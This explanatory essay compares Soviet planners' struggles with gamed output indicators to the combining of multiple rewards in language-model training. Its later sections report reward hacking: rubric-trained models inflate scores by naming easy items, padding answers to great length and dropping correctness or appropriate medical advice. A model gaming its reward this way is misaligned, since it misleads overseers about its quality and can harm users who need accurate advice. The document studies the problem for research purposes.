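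A Soviet document of 1934 gives some idea of the overpricing. The "unchanged" prices of metal products in general were 1.54 times American prices of 1926/27. New products were priced at four or five times import prices or more, and some mining machinery at 12 times. Farm machinery, which factories had learned to mass-produce, cost at most 1.3 times as much as imports. One would expect this pattern if high starting costs were the main cause, although general inflation also raised the prices at which new goods entered the lists.

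In 1935 the planners introduced a correction. An enterprise had to divide the current price of a new product by a deflator, which it calculated from a similar product it already made:

deflator = 1935 price of the existing product / its "unchanged" price

If a new machine sells for 30,000 rubles and the factory compares it with an old machine whose price has risen from 4,000 to 12,000 rubles since 1926/27, the deflator is 3 and the new machine counts as 10,000 rubles of output. But the factory could choose the comparison, and it might prefer a machine it had introduced in 1934, which also sold for 12,000 rubles and had entered the price list at 10,000. The deflator would then be only 1.2, and the same new machine would count as 25,000 rubles. Nobody in Moscow had defined "similar", and the commission that checked the calculations had too few staff to supervise tens of thousands of prices.

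The regulators also had a rule that a revised price list should not change a ministry's total output by more than 1 per cent. This prevented ministries from raising their old prices across the board, because they had to balance every increase with a cut. But it also protected new products that were already overpriced, because cutting their prices would have lowered output figures the government had published and plans it had announced. Officials managed to cut furniture prices only because they were raising the prices of sawn timber and plywood at the same time.

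By 1947 current prices were 25 times the "unchanged" ones in parts of the light and food industries, but equal to them in shipbuilding. Nikolai Voznesenskii, the head of Gosplan, switched output planning to current wholesale prices from January 1949, with an index to remove any price rises between the plan and the report. He lost his post that March and was later executed. Planners kept using the old prices to check the five-year plan until the end of 1950, and in 1953 they returned to "unchanged" prices, now based on 1952. Historians can only guess at the politics behind the reversal.

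Harrison concludes that the "unchanged" prices limited gaming without ending it. A factory could no longer inflate its output just by charging more for an old product. It had to bring out a new product, or one it could pass off as new, which took work. Berliner used the term "simulated innovation" for relaunching an old product with trivial changes, or changes for the worse, to get a higher price. Harrison found no direct evidence of this practice before 1950, though it became well known afterwards.

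The CIA's *Comparing Planned and Actual Growth of Industrial Output in Centrally Planned Economies* (1980) reports that overpriced new products were still distorting the figures in the 1970s. In 1977 Soviet industry reported growth of 5.7 per cent against a planned 5.6, and all but two industrial ministries fulfilled their plans. Yet more than two thirds of the individual products with published figures fell short of their targets. This count weights minor and major products equally and does not show the size of the shortfalls. The CIA also attributes part of the gap to double counting, since coking coal was counted once as coal and again in the value of steel. Even so, industry could hardly have met its plan in any real sense if most of its products had missed their targets.

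### The indicators return

After 1965 enterprises could plan their own labour productivity and costs. Kushnirsky says the arrangement began to deteriorate within a few years, because an enterprise's bonus fund grew with its sales even if it had raised them by spending more on materials or wages. In 1973 the government made labour productivity a binding target again. Productivity was output divided by the number of employees, and enterprises already had output targets, so this amounted to tighter control over hiring.

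A productivity target still allowed a factory to hire more workers if its output grew enough. Suppose a factory with 1,000 workers has to produce 100 million rubles' worth of goods, or 100,000 rubles per worker. If it produces 110 million, it can employ 1,100 people and meet the target. The government wanted to hold down the populations of Moscow and Leningrad, so it also limited the number of employees at enterprises there.

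Costs caused more disagreement. Kushnirsky read several memos in which Gosplan specialists recommended restoring the cost target that the reform had dropped. But new and better products often cost more to make, and the leadership had declared 1971–75 the "period of quality". The planners instead tightened the norms for how much metal, fuel and electricity enterprises could use per unit of output. They could relax these norms for new technology, which an overall cost target would not have allowed.

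Norms of this kind required planners to know each factory's output in tons or pieces, and the list of products in central plans began to grow again. The annual plans of 1968–70 covered about 2,700 products, and the 1981 plan covered about 4,000, almost as many as in 1963–64. For 1981, Gosplan also drew up about 2,000 material balances, tables that compare a product's expected supply with the demand for it, and the ministries drew up 25,000 more.

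In 1976 planners added a target for the share of top-quality goods. By then the bonus fund depended on output growth, profitability, productivity growth, product quality and deliveries. Enterprises in the same industry could have different formulas, and the reward for meeting the same target changed a good deal from year to year.

Kushnirsky describes a regular cycle. The authorities introduce an indicator as a remedy, its faults become apparent, specialists write memos about them, and a few years later another indicator takes its place. He gives two reasons why nobody discussed the faults beforehand. Officials had to show that they were doing something about bad results. Planners who wanted to do their best could not propose changing the principles of the system, so they replaced one indicator with another and hoped the new one would have smaller faults.

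The planners also looked for a single number to measure how demanding an enterprise's plan was. Kushnirsky's institute began this work in the late 1960s. One proposal multiplied labour productivity by the share of capacity in use, and another took the square root of their sum. Gosplan ordered trial calculations several times, but in 1980 it adopted instructions that returned to four familiar measures (capacity use, productivity, quality and cost) and left the supervising organization to choose one or two as the main criterion. Nobody had found a defensible way to decide how many points of quality were worth a point of productivity. Sending teams to inspect factories' capacity had worked better, but enterprises still hid capacity.

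### Deliveries that did not cancel out

In a total measured in rubles, a surplus of one product can hide a shortage of another. Fines for broken contracts had not prevented this, partly because they did not directly affect the bonus fund. In 1976–77 the planners worked out a correction that directly affected the fund.

Suppose an enterprise has contracts for 100 million rubles' worth of goods. It delivers 12 million too little on some of them and 15 million too much on others. Its actual sales are

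100 − 12 + 15 = 103 million rubles,

which is 3 per cent above the plan. For the purposes of the bonus fund, Gosplan subtracted the shortfalls and ignored the surpluses:

100 − 12 = 88 million rubles.

Extra deliveries to one customer could no longer make up for missing deliveries to another. A similar rule measured in tons would have turned the Ministry of Ferrous Metallurgy's 1954 surplus of rolled metal into a shortfall.

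The rule was well aimed and reduced bonus funds by 128 million rubles in 1979, but Kushnirsky reports that deliveries hardly improved. Planners had trouble identifying the violations that deserved a penalty. Plans, product assortments and delivery terms changed many times during the year, and prices rose. If a ministry cut a factory's target for an awkward product in October, the shortfall could disappear from the accounts without the customer receiving anything.

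The ministries, which had their own results to protect, had been able to make such changes since 1967, after consulting Gosplan. Kushnirsky does not say how many changes served to hide a failure, and many must have been honest responses to late supplies. The rule was hard to enforce because one factory's failure could begin with a failure by its supplier.

### Net output and the 1979 decree

In July 1979 a party and government decree removed sales revenue as the main basis for bonuses. The new system formally had two main indicators, labour productivity and the share of high-quality products, but Kushnirsky counts five measures that affected the bonus. He counts net output and the number of employees separately, because productivity was now the first divided by the second, and adds quality, profit and deliveries. Profit affected the bonus because incentive funds were a percentage of it, and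 missed deliveries reduced that percentage.

Net output was supposed to remove the reward for using costly materials. It counts only the value an enterprise adds, which is roughly its wages and profit. The following example compares two goods that take the same machine time:

| Rubles per unit | Good A | Good B |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | 70 | 20 |
| Wages | 20 | 45 |
| Profit | 10 | 15 |
| Sales price | 100 | 80 |
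| Net output | 30 | 60 |

A factory with a sales target will prefer product A, which brings in 25 per cent more revenue than product B for the same use of its machines. If its target is net output, it will prefer B, which adds twice as much to that total. Neither figure shows whether users need more of A or more of B. Only prices could show that, but Soviet planners set prices largely according to costs.

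Enterprises did not calculate their actual net output, because many could not say how much of their overhead belonged to each product. The planners gave every product a fixed norm, built up as

norm = *W*(1 + *K*) + *P*.

Here *W* is the wages of production workers, *K* is the ratio of managers' and other staff's pay to those wages, and *P* is a standard profit, calculated on costs other than materials. If the workers making a pump earn 300 rubles, *K* is 0.2 and the standard profit is 90 rubles, the norm for each pump is 450 rubles of net output. A factory that wastes labour is still credited with 450 rubles per pump, so waste cannot raise the indicator directly, but the factory can still choose the products with the most generous norms. Kushnirsky remarks that such a norm is much like a price, and the planners had to keep revising the averages as factories added and dropped products.

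He expected factories to switch to labour-intensive goods. The decree limited the number of employees to prevent this, but he thought factories could still favour such goods within the limit. They would also ask for as many workers as possible when the plan was drawn up, and could then raise productivity a little each year by letting a few go.

The effect on the choice of goods is less certain than Kushnirsky suggests, because it depends on what a factory is short of. In the example, A yields 1.50 rubles of net output for each ruble of wages and B only 1.33, so a factory with idle machines and too few workers might score higher on productivity by making A. But in most industries the wage fund now grew with net output, which was a reason to prefer B. Kushnirsky completed his study in 1981, when the system was still new, so his account of net output is a forecast.

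Having five measures also gave managers more ways to recover from a bad result. An enterprise that did poorly on quality might make up the loss on productivity. Managers could also use about 30 special bonus funds for particular achievements to offset penalties. Adding indicators left fewer things unmeasured but reduced the weight of each indicator.

Hewett calls the 1979 decree "virtually stillborn". That same year, the American economist Gertrude Schroeder described Soviet policy as a "treadmill of reforms". Hewett borrows the phrase and adds that Western specialists were on the treadmill too, recommending reform year after year. Schroeder used the image again in the subtitle of *Soviet economic "reform" decrees* (1983), "more steps on the treadmill". In *Economic Reform of Socialism* (1990), she argues that the reforms of Khrushchev and Brezhnev failed because they left the essential features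 of Stalin's economic system in place.

The image fits the list of indicators well, since productivity targets and the 4,000 planned products both came back. Still, the "unchanged" prices did stop factories from inflating the value of old products, and the economy would probably have been worse without them. Gaming continued, but nobody can tell how much of it the corrections prevented, because there is no Soviet industry of 1979 without the delivery rule or the productivity target to compare with.

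### The ratchet

A factory that did well could expect a harder plan the next year, an effect economists call the ratchet. Better indicators did not solve this problem, which Liberman had hoped to fix with stable norms. Once the plan is set, a manager may hold back output to avoid a higher target later. Weitzman, in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976), separates this from the simpler problem that managers understate what they can do while the plan is being drawn up.

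Raising a factory's target after it exceeds the old one can cancel the reward for the extra output. Suppose a factory earns 100 rubles for each unit above its target, and the planners raise the next target by half of any excess. One extra unit this year earns 100 rubles. Next year's target is half a unit higher, which costs the factory 50 rubles if its output returns to normal. The year after, the target is still a quarter of a unit higher and the loss is 25 rubles, then 12.50, and so on. The losses add up to 100 rubles, so the factory's only gain is getting the money early.

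If the manager discounts the future at a rate *r* a year and the planners pass on a share *s* of any excess, the part of the bonus that remains is

*r* / (*r* + *s*).

*The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) analysed a manager's choices over many periods, with uncertain output and an explicit rule for adjusting targets to past results. If half of any output above target is added to the next target, and the manager's discount rate is 10 per cent, an extra 100 rubles of bonus now is worth about 17 after subtracting the bonuses lost to higher targets later. A manager who expects to leave next year will care much less about later targets and may produce as much as possible now.

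Planners had good reason to use past results, which were among the best evidence they had of what a factory could do. In *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole start from the fact that a firm knows more about its capacity than the central planner does. The firm's performance reveals some of this information, and the planner revises the incentives accordingly. Promising never to revise them would encourage effort, but the planner would then have to keep a target even after learning that it was easy.

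Evidence from outside the Soviet Union suggests that the ratchet effect depends on the setting. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports experiments on performance pay in which workers held back substantially when there was no competition in the labour market, and hardly at all when there was. *The Ratchet Effect*, which uses annual surveys of company managers from 2011 to 2019, found that targets rose after good results but did not find the expected loss of incentive. A Soviet enterprise was closer to the experiment without competition, since it could not leave its ministry for one that set fairer targets.

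### Bonuses for ambitious plans

Under a 1965 rule, enterprises earned less for output above the plan than for output promised in it. According to Kushnirsky, this led them to set even lower targets. Promising more increased the risk of missing the plan, for which managers faced punishment. A lower target also left more output above the plan, which could make up for the lower rate per unit.

From 1971 the government introduced a more careful formula, which Weitzman describes in three stages. First, the planners propose a target and a bonus for meeting it. The enterprise may then choose a higher or lower target, which changes its planned bonus by an amount β per unit of difference. After production, the enterprise receives a smaller amount, α, for each unit above its chosen target, or loses a larger amount, γ, for each unit below. The official rules required α to be at least 30 per cent less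 than β, and γ at least 30 per cent more.

For example, the planners might propose a target of 100 units and a bonus of 50,000 rubles, with α = 7,000, β = 10,000 and γ = 13,000. The manager knows the factory can make 110 units.

| Target the manager chooses | Planned bonus | Adjustment for producing 110 | Bonus received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50,000 | +70,000 | 120,000 |
| 110 | 150,000 | 0 | 150,000 |
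| 120 | 250,000 | −130,000 | 120,000 |

The manager does best by telling the truth. If output is uncertain, the same reasoning determines how cautious to be. Raising the target by one unit gains β − α if the factory turns out to reach it and loses γ − β if it doesn't. A manager who wants the highest average bonus will raise the target until the two balance, at which point the chance of fulfilling the plan is

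(γ − β) / (γ − α).

In the example, the chance of meeting the target is 3,000/6,000, or one half. If the planners raise the penalty γ to 20,000 rubles, the manager will choose a lower target, with a 77 per cent chance of success. Managers who dislike risk will choose a lower one still. Planners could set the penalty to suit the product. A shortage of ball bearings stops other factories, so planners would want a high penalty and a cautious target. For a less critical good, they might accept more frequent failures.

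Weitzman thought the scheme clever but reserved judgment on how it would work in practice. He had found no sign that Soviet planners had seriously analysed how large the coefficients should be, and some enterprises reportedly had trouble understanding the procedure. The scheme also only weakened the ratchet. Planners were supposed to fix the targets and coefficients for five years, which delayed the punishment for good results, but an enterprise in the fifth year still had reason to hold back so that the next plan's targets would be lower.

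Even the five-year promise seems to have been unreliable. Kushnirsky observed that the rewards for meeting the same target varied substantially over time, and he says that enterprises went on hiding their capacity. Weitzman's mathematics assumes that managers believe the coefficients will stay the same, so this evidence does not refute it, but it does suggest that managers had little reason to believe that.

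The actual formula was also more complicated than the example, because it covered several indicators at once. Kushnirsky gives a general version from Berliner:

planned bonus fund = *B* + *W*(*k*₁Δ*V* + *k*₂Δ*P* + *k*₃Δ*L*)

*B* is the bonus fund set in the five-year plan, and *W* is the enterprise's wage bill in the year before the plan began. Δ*V*, Δ*P* and Δ*L* are the amounts by which the enterprise's new targets for output growth, profit rate and productivity growth exceed those in the five-year plan. The three coefficients set the weight of each increase.

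Suppose a factory has a wage bill of 10 million rubles and receives 0.3 per cent of it for each percentage point of output growth and 0.2 per cent for each point of productivity growth. If the factory promises two points more output growth and two points less productivity growth, it gains 20,000 rubles. It has made no false promise, and whether anyone else benefits depends on whether the planners chose the right coefficients.

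### Measured and unmeasured work

The ambitious-plan formula can get a manager to forecast an indicator honestly, but it doesn't make the indicator a good measure of what planners want. Weitzman assumed that the factory's inputs and product mix were fixed, so his analysis did not address this problem. In practice, a mill could honestly promise 110,000 tons of steel sheet and deliver it on time, even if all the sheet was too thick.

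*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains in general terms why this happens. It is about ordinary employment rather than Soviet planning, and one of its main examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics replied that teachers would spend their time on the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Both could be right, because a bonus affects how people divide their effort as well as how hard they work.

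In the model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure only the first. Suppose the measurement is accurate and the worker also makes some effort on the second task without being paid for it. The best bonus for another unit of effort on the first task is then

bonus = *B*₁ − *mB*₂.

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are what another unit of effort on each task is worth to the employer, and *m* is the effort the worker withdraws from the second task for each unit added to the first. If *B*₁ is 10, *B*₂ is 8 and *m* is one half, the bonus should be 6. If *m* is one, meaning that every unit added to the first task is taken from the second, the bonus should be 2. If the tasks help each other, *m* is negative and the bonus should be more than 10.

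An employer who looked only at the first task would set the bonus at 10 in every case. Measuring that task more accurately would not fix this mistake, because the loss occurs in the unmeasured task.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best bonus is sometimes zero. Their example is a building contractor who has to work carefully, which the customer cannot measure, and finish on time, which the customer can. They assume that the job is worth nothing without some care, that an hour on either task tires the contractor equally, and that contractors will do a certain amount of work for a fixed fee. A contractor on a fixed fee doesn't mind how to divide those hours and will follow the customer's wishes. Any bonus for speed, however small, makes an hour spent on speed more profitable than an hour spent on care, so the contractor puts all the effort into speed and the job is worth nothing to the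 customer.

Real contractors are less extreme because they also care about reputation and pride, but Kushnirsky describes similar behavior on Soviet work sites. Some ministries and enterprises could pay a team a fixed sum for completing a job, however long it took. The teams worked very hard and sometimes ignored safety rules to finish sooner, and injuries were common.

Under the model, Soviet planners had reason to add indicators but also to be careful with them. A quality target can draw effort back to quality if it measures quality reasonably well. But if durability, for example, is still unmeasured, stronger rewards for everything else may make it worse. The alternative is to weaken all the bonuses, which makes sense only if people will do useful work without them. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that they will, up to a point. Harrison, however, describes Soviet producers as wanting to live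 quietly and get paid without too much effort. A planner who accepted that description would have had good reason to keep the bonuses strong.

Another of their remedies is to divide the work, giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to someone else. A school can have one teacher for basic skills, who can earn a bonus, and another for creative writing, who is paid a fixed salary. A steel mill cannot divide tonnage and thickness between workers in this way, because every sheet has both a weight and a thickness.

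Rewarding one quality of a language model's answer can also worsen another, even though a model does not get tired. Fuller answers are usually longer, so training that rewards fullness will tend to make answers less concise. Developers can add a reward for brevity, but they then have to decide how much fullness to trade for it.

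## Combining several rewards in AI training

A developer who rewards both fullness and brevity has two scores for every response, but the training algorithm needs a single number to compare responses. Usually the developer multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. The survey *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) lists the Chinese model Kimi k1.5 as an example. Its developers combined automatic checks of answers, a reward model and a reward for length. The rule for combining scores determines whether a good score on one objective can make up for a bad score on another.

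### Sums, minimums and thresholds

Suppose one answer scores 14 for accuracy and 3 for clarity, and another scores 8 for both.

| Rule | 14 and 3 | 8 and 8 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 8.5 | 8 | 14 and 3 |
| Minimum | 3 | 8 | 8 and 8 |
| Accuracy, if clarity is at least 5 | fails | 8 | 8 and 8 |

When the scores are averaged, six extra points for accuracy outweigh five missing points for clarity. The developer can reverse the result by lowering the weight on accuracy below 5/11, or about 45 per cent. But this only changes how many extra points for accuracy make up for each missing point for clarity. With a weight of 40 per cent on accuracy, an answer with 16 for accuracy and 3 for clarity would still beat the balanced one.

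If every weight is positive, the result with the highest weighted sum cannot be improved on one objective without losing on another, as *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) explains. This guarantee is weak, since the answer scoring 14 and 3 can satisfy it. Fixed weights can also miss some of the best compromises, according to *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026). If the possible answers score 10 and 2, 2 and 10, or 5 and 5, one of the lopsided answers will always have a weighted average of at least 6, while the balanced answer gets 5. The balanced answer therefore never wins, although neither of the others beats it on both objectives.

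The minimum rule would choose the balanced answer, but it gives no credit for improving anything except the weakest score. An answer with 14 and 3 scores no higher than one with 3 and 3. The rule also makes sense only if 8 points for accuracy and 8 for clarity mean roughly the same thing. A threshold does not require the two scales to be comparable, but somebody has to decide where to set it.

### When a reward omits something people value

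None of these rules can protect an objective that has no score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when such an omission does serious harm. Holmstrom and Milgrom had studied a similar problem with employees whose work an employer can only partly measure. The AI result rests on these premises:

1. People value several attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better.
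2. Resources are limited, so beyond some point an AI system can raise one attribute only by lowering another.
3. The reward depends on some of the attributes but not all of them.
4. The system keeps optimizing until the reward is as high as it can go, or grows without limit.
5. Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, if each attribute becomes steadily less valuable, relative to the resources it takes, as it increases.
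6. At least one omitted attribute can fall very low.

These premises imply that optimization eventually leaves people worse off than they were at the start. For any level of welfare, however bad, optimization will end at or below that level if the lowest value the omitted attribute can take is low enough. This happens because the system can always take a little more from an omitted attribute and use the freed resources to increase a rewarded one.

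Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total welfare is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and no value can fall below zero. As the system increases a reward that covers only revenue and engagement, welfare first rises from 16 to 20, when all four values are 5. Welfare then falls to 14.1 as the reward continues to rise, until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 and the other two are zero.

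If the designers add diversity to the reward, the system ends with three values of about 5.8, and welfare is 17.3. With all four attributes in the reward, welfare reaches 20. Adding objectives therefore helps in this example, but rewarding three of the four attributes is safe only because well-being, the one left out, cannot fall below zero. If the omitted attribute can fall far enough, a reward that covers all the others can do as much damage as a reward that covers only one.

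The designers can also do well by rewarding only a few attributes if they keep revising which ones. At the start of the example, a small amount of resources adds seven times as much to revenue or engagement as it would to diversity or well-being, so revenue and engagement are the right attributes to reward until all four values reach 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that rewarding the attributes with the highest return improves welfare for a while, as long as the system doesn't waste resources. People then have to change the reward or stop the system before the gains turn into losses, so they need to know which attributes matter most at each point, including those that are hard to measure.

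The fourth premise is the easiest to dispute because real training runs end, and a developer may stop long before the eventual outcome the result describes. The result also doesn't apply to gains that don't make anything else worse, such as fixing an error that makes an answer both less accurate and less clear.

Adding an objective that is only a means to another can also do harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which reaching the real goal brings a large reward but is followed by a long time in an ordinary state. If the reward function gives even a little credit for an intermediate step, the system earns more reward on average by staying at that step than by going on to the goal.

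### Training towards targets

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, replaced fixed reward weights with targets. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of a conversation. One reward measured how closely the line's wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. They judged quality by averaging several automatic measures that were not part of the reward.

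"Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF" reports that training a model on either of two rewards alone made quality rise and then fall. The paper calls the reward score at which quality peaked a "proxy point". Because the two rewards were correlated, the best pair of scores for training on both differed from the two separate proxy points.

The method keeps the policy as close as possible to the starting model while bringing each reward to its target. In simplified form, training maximizes

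closeness + μ₁(*r*₁ − θ₁) + μ₂(*r*₂ − θ₂),

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the rewards and θ₁ and θ₂ are their targets. The weights μ₁ and μ₂ change during training. A weight rises while its reward is below the target and falls once the reward is above it. In the version that worked best, a weight could become negative, so that training pushed an excessive score back down.

Two versions of this method produced better text than fixed weights, even though the researchers had tuned those weights over ten runs. The best version also held up better when they trained three times as long. But the targets had to be about right. Quality levelled off early when they were 10 per cent too low, and overoptimization returned when they were 10 per cent too high.

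This is an early result with a tiny model, two rewards and no human judges. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later used the method as a baseline with a language model as the reward model. The method's main limitation, whatever the model's size, is that someone needs at least occasional access to the true measure of quality to find the targets, as Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge.

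### Rubrics

By 2026 much of the research on combining objectives concerned rubrics, each a list of criteria for a good response to a particular prompt. For a question about chest pain, one criterion might be that the answer tells the user to call an ambulance. A second language model, the judge, checks the response against each criterion, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria the response meets.

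Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts, using reference answers as a guide. Essential criteria had a weight of 1, criteria about avoiding common mistakes 0.9, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. They then used the criteria as the reward to train a model with 7 billion parameters. Its score on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians, was up to 31 per cent higher than that of a model trained on a judge's overall mark from 1 to 10. Using the same general criteria for every prompt worked less well than using criteria written for each prompt.

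The best results came from giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall mark. With a weighted sum, meeting four optional criteria earns 1.2 points, which more than makes up for missing an essential one. HealthBench also scores answers by rubrics, so its scores alone cannot show whether the answers got worse in ways that rubrics miss. But the model also improved by up to 7 per cent on a multiple-choice science test, which suggests some of the gain was real.

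Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked for gaming of individual criteria. They trained models with a weak or a strong judge and had three leading models check the results. With the weak judge on medical prompts, all three rejected 39 per cent of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65 per cent by the end. The judge's most common error was giving credit when a response met only one of a criterion's two requirements. With the strong judge, the share that all three rejected stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

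A stronger judge solved only part of the problem. After medical training with the strong judge, the three leading models rated the trained model's answers better on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they rated the untrained model's answers better on 78.4 per cent. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

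Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the criteria themselves were responsible. The rubrics they examined gave about 90 per cent of their weight to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 per cent to being correct or leaving something out. Listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. Their evidence is a correlation, and the judges that preferred the untrained model were also AI systems, but the pattern is what one would expect from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument.

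### When easy criteria pay for hard ones

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests a different explanation, that the damage comes from adding the criteria up. It kept the medical criteria the same and changed how they were combined. In the table, "coverage" is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each conversation, and "appropriateness" is the score on separate criteria, also written by physicians, about whether the answer gets the main decision right. Neither set was used as the training reward. The model had 4 billion parameters, and the scores are averages over three training runs.

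| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |

With the weighted sum, the model learned to write answers about four times as long. In response to "My baby has a fever", it wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both criteria for appropriateness.

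The researchers found the incentive before training the model, by editing its answers and recording how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Even a harmless paraphrase changed the reward by about one point.

Grouping makes it harder to profit from easy criteria. For yes-or-no criteria, requiring all of them to hold is the same as taking the minimum. Suppose a group has two easy criteria, which the model meets 90 per cent of the time, and a hard one, which it meets 20 per cent of the time. If these chances are independent, the model earns the group's reward with probability

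0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.162.

A one-percentage-point increase in the chance of meeting a criterion adds 0.18 points to this probability if the criterion is an easy one and 0.81 points if it is the hard one. In a weighted sum with equal weights, both improvements would raise the reward equally.

Putting every criterion into one group worked about as well for appropriateness but gave lower coverage. The training algorithm learns by comparing several responses to the same prompt, and in about two thirds of cases they all received the same reward, so it had nothing to learn from.

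Grouping the original criteria recovered only about a third of the lost appropriateness, so adding up the scores cannot fully explain the loss. Missing criteria may account for some of the rest, although cancelling a group's reward when an answer had a fault such as delaying urgent care added only about two points. Even the best grouped version earned more reward by adding material, and its answers were about three times as long as the untrained model's. But in creative and other writing tasks, appropriateness rose by 16 points under the weighted sum.

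### Why new weights often fail

Changing the weights did not help in the medical experiment, and Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, found much the same in mathematics. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters to give correct answers of no more than 4,000 tokens (pieces of words). With equal weights on correctness and length, the share of overlong answers on AIME, a set of hard competition problems, fell from 85.6 to 2.1 per cent, but accuracy also fell, from 55.4 to 50.2 per cent. The model learned to keep answers short first because that was easier than getting them right. Halving the weight on length hardly changed the share of overlong answers.

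The usual training algorithm, GRPO, caused part of the problem. It compares responses to the same prompt and rescales their total rewards. If one of two responses earns nothing, the other gets the same rescaled score whether it is both correct and short or only one of these. Liu and colleagues rescaled each reward separately before adding them, which raised accuracy to 53.1 per cent. They then added a threshold by giving the length reward only to correct answers. With both changes, accuracy reached 57.7 per cent, higher than the untrained model's, and 12.3 per cent of answers were too long.

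In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) left out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that a trick for meeting one criterion would not always raise the reward. With the full rubric, a medical model's score from the training judge rose to 72 per cent, while its score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2 per cent and then fell. Over the last third of training, the stronger judge's score averaged 28.2 per cent with the full rubric and 30.1 per cent when about half the criteria were left out. On science prompts, the averages were 50.4 and 57.4 per cent. The stronger judge's scores peaked at similar levels with and without dropout, so dropout mainly slowed the decline. Another method, which gave more weight to criteria on which responses differed, averaged 27 per cent on the medical prompts, worse than the full rubric without reweighting. Yang and colleagues suggest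 that it put extra pressure on the criteria the model was learning to game.

Another approach is to train on one kind of criterion at a time. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) rotated between accuracy, completeness, following instructions, awareness of context and communication. This beat a weighted sum at all four model sizes they tried. The largest model, for example, scored 0.788 on HealthBench, compared with 0.762 using the weighted sum. But they trained and tested on the same kind of rubric, so the result is weak evidence about gaming. *MetaRubric* (2026) goes further by revising the criteria during training in response to the model's errors, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend.

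### Soviet bonuses and AI rewards

The Soviet bonus formula that Kushnirsky describes was also a weighted sum, so success on one measure could offset failure on another, as it could under the five measures of 1979. Like the medical model, managers were rewarded for concentrating on whatever was easiest to raise, because the bonus depended on the result, regardless of how hard it was to achieve.

The Soviet rule closest to grouped criteria was the delivery correction of 1976–77, which stopped surpluses from offsetting shortfalls. Its poor results are weak evidence against grouping criteria in AI training, because ministries could change the plan of a factory that was failing to meet it, whereas a model in training has no way to get a failed criterion removed.

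A developer can also repeat an experiment. The medical study started from the same model each time, changed one part of the reward, and repeated the training three times. Soviet planners usually changed the rules for a whole industry while prices, supplies and plans were also changing. They held trials, but with selected enterprises, so the results were hard to interpret. Factories had produced under a bonus rule for a year or more before planners knew how it had worked.

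This advantage is smaller for the largest models, which cost far more to train than the models in these experiments. It also depends on having a second measure of success. A developer who looked only at coverage would have seen it rise from 26.6 to 32.1 under the weighted sum and would have had no reason to repeat the training.

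## The State Quality Mark and state inspectors

Each Soviet factory had a second measure of success, approval by its own department of technical control. The department tested or sampled the factory's goods, and formally the factory could deliver only what the department approved. But the head of technical control answered to the director, whose bonus depended on output.

Markevich and Harrison (2006), in *Quality, experience, and monopoly*, used formerly secret files on the arms industry to study what happened when control chiefs and factory directors disagreed. Before the war, a control chief at an armament factory refused to approve defective goods without a written order. The director gave way, then dismissed the chief two months later. Another chief tried to cable the ministry about pressure from management, but the director stopped the cable, saying that control chiefs could contact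 the ministry only through their directors. When control chiefs met at the Ministry of Armament in October 1947, they all wanted their departments made independent of the directors.

Putting technical control staff under the ministry might not have helped, because the ministry had an output plan too. After the Red Etna factory fell short of its plan for 1940, a ministry official complained that technical control had rejected everything to be on the safe side. The official went through the warehouse labelling goods as serviceable, and the factory got a new control chief.

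Criminal penalties did not work as a substitute for inspection. In November 1929, the Central Executive Committee and the Council of People's Commissars of the USSR issued *Poor Work Declared a Crime*, a decree that made managers criminally liable for inferior goods, in response to enterprises that were cutting costs by lowering quality. The government strengthened the decree in 1933, but by 1939 the new version was not being enforced.

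### A certificate of quality

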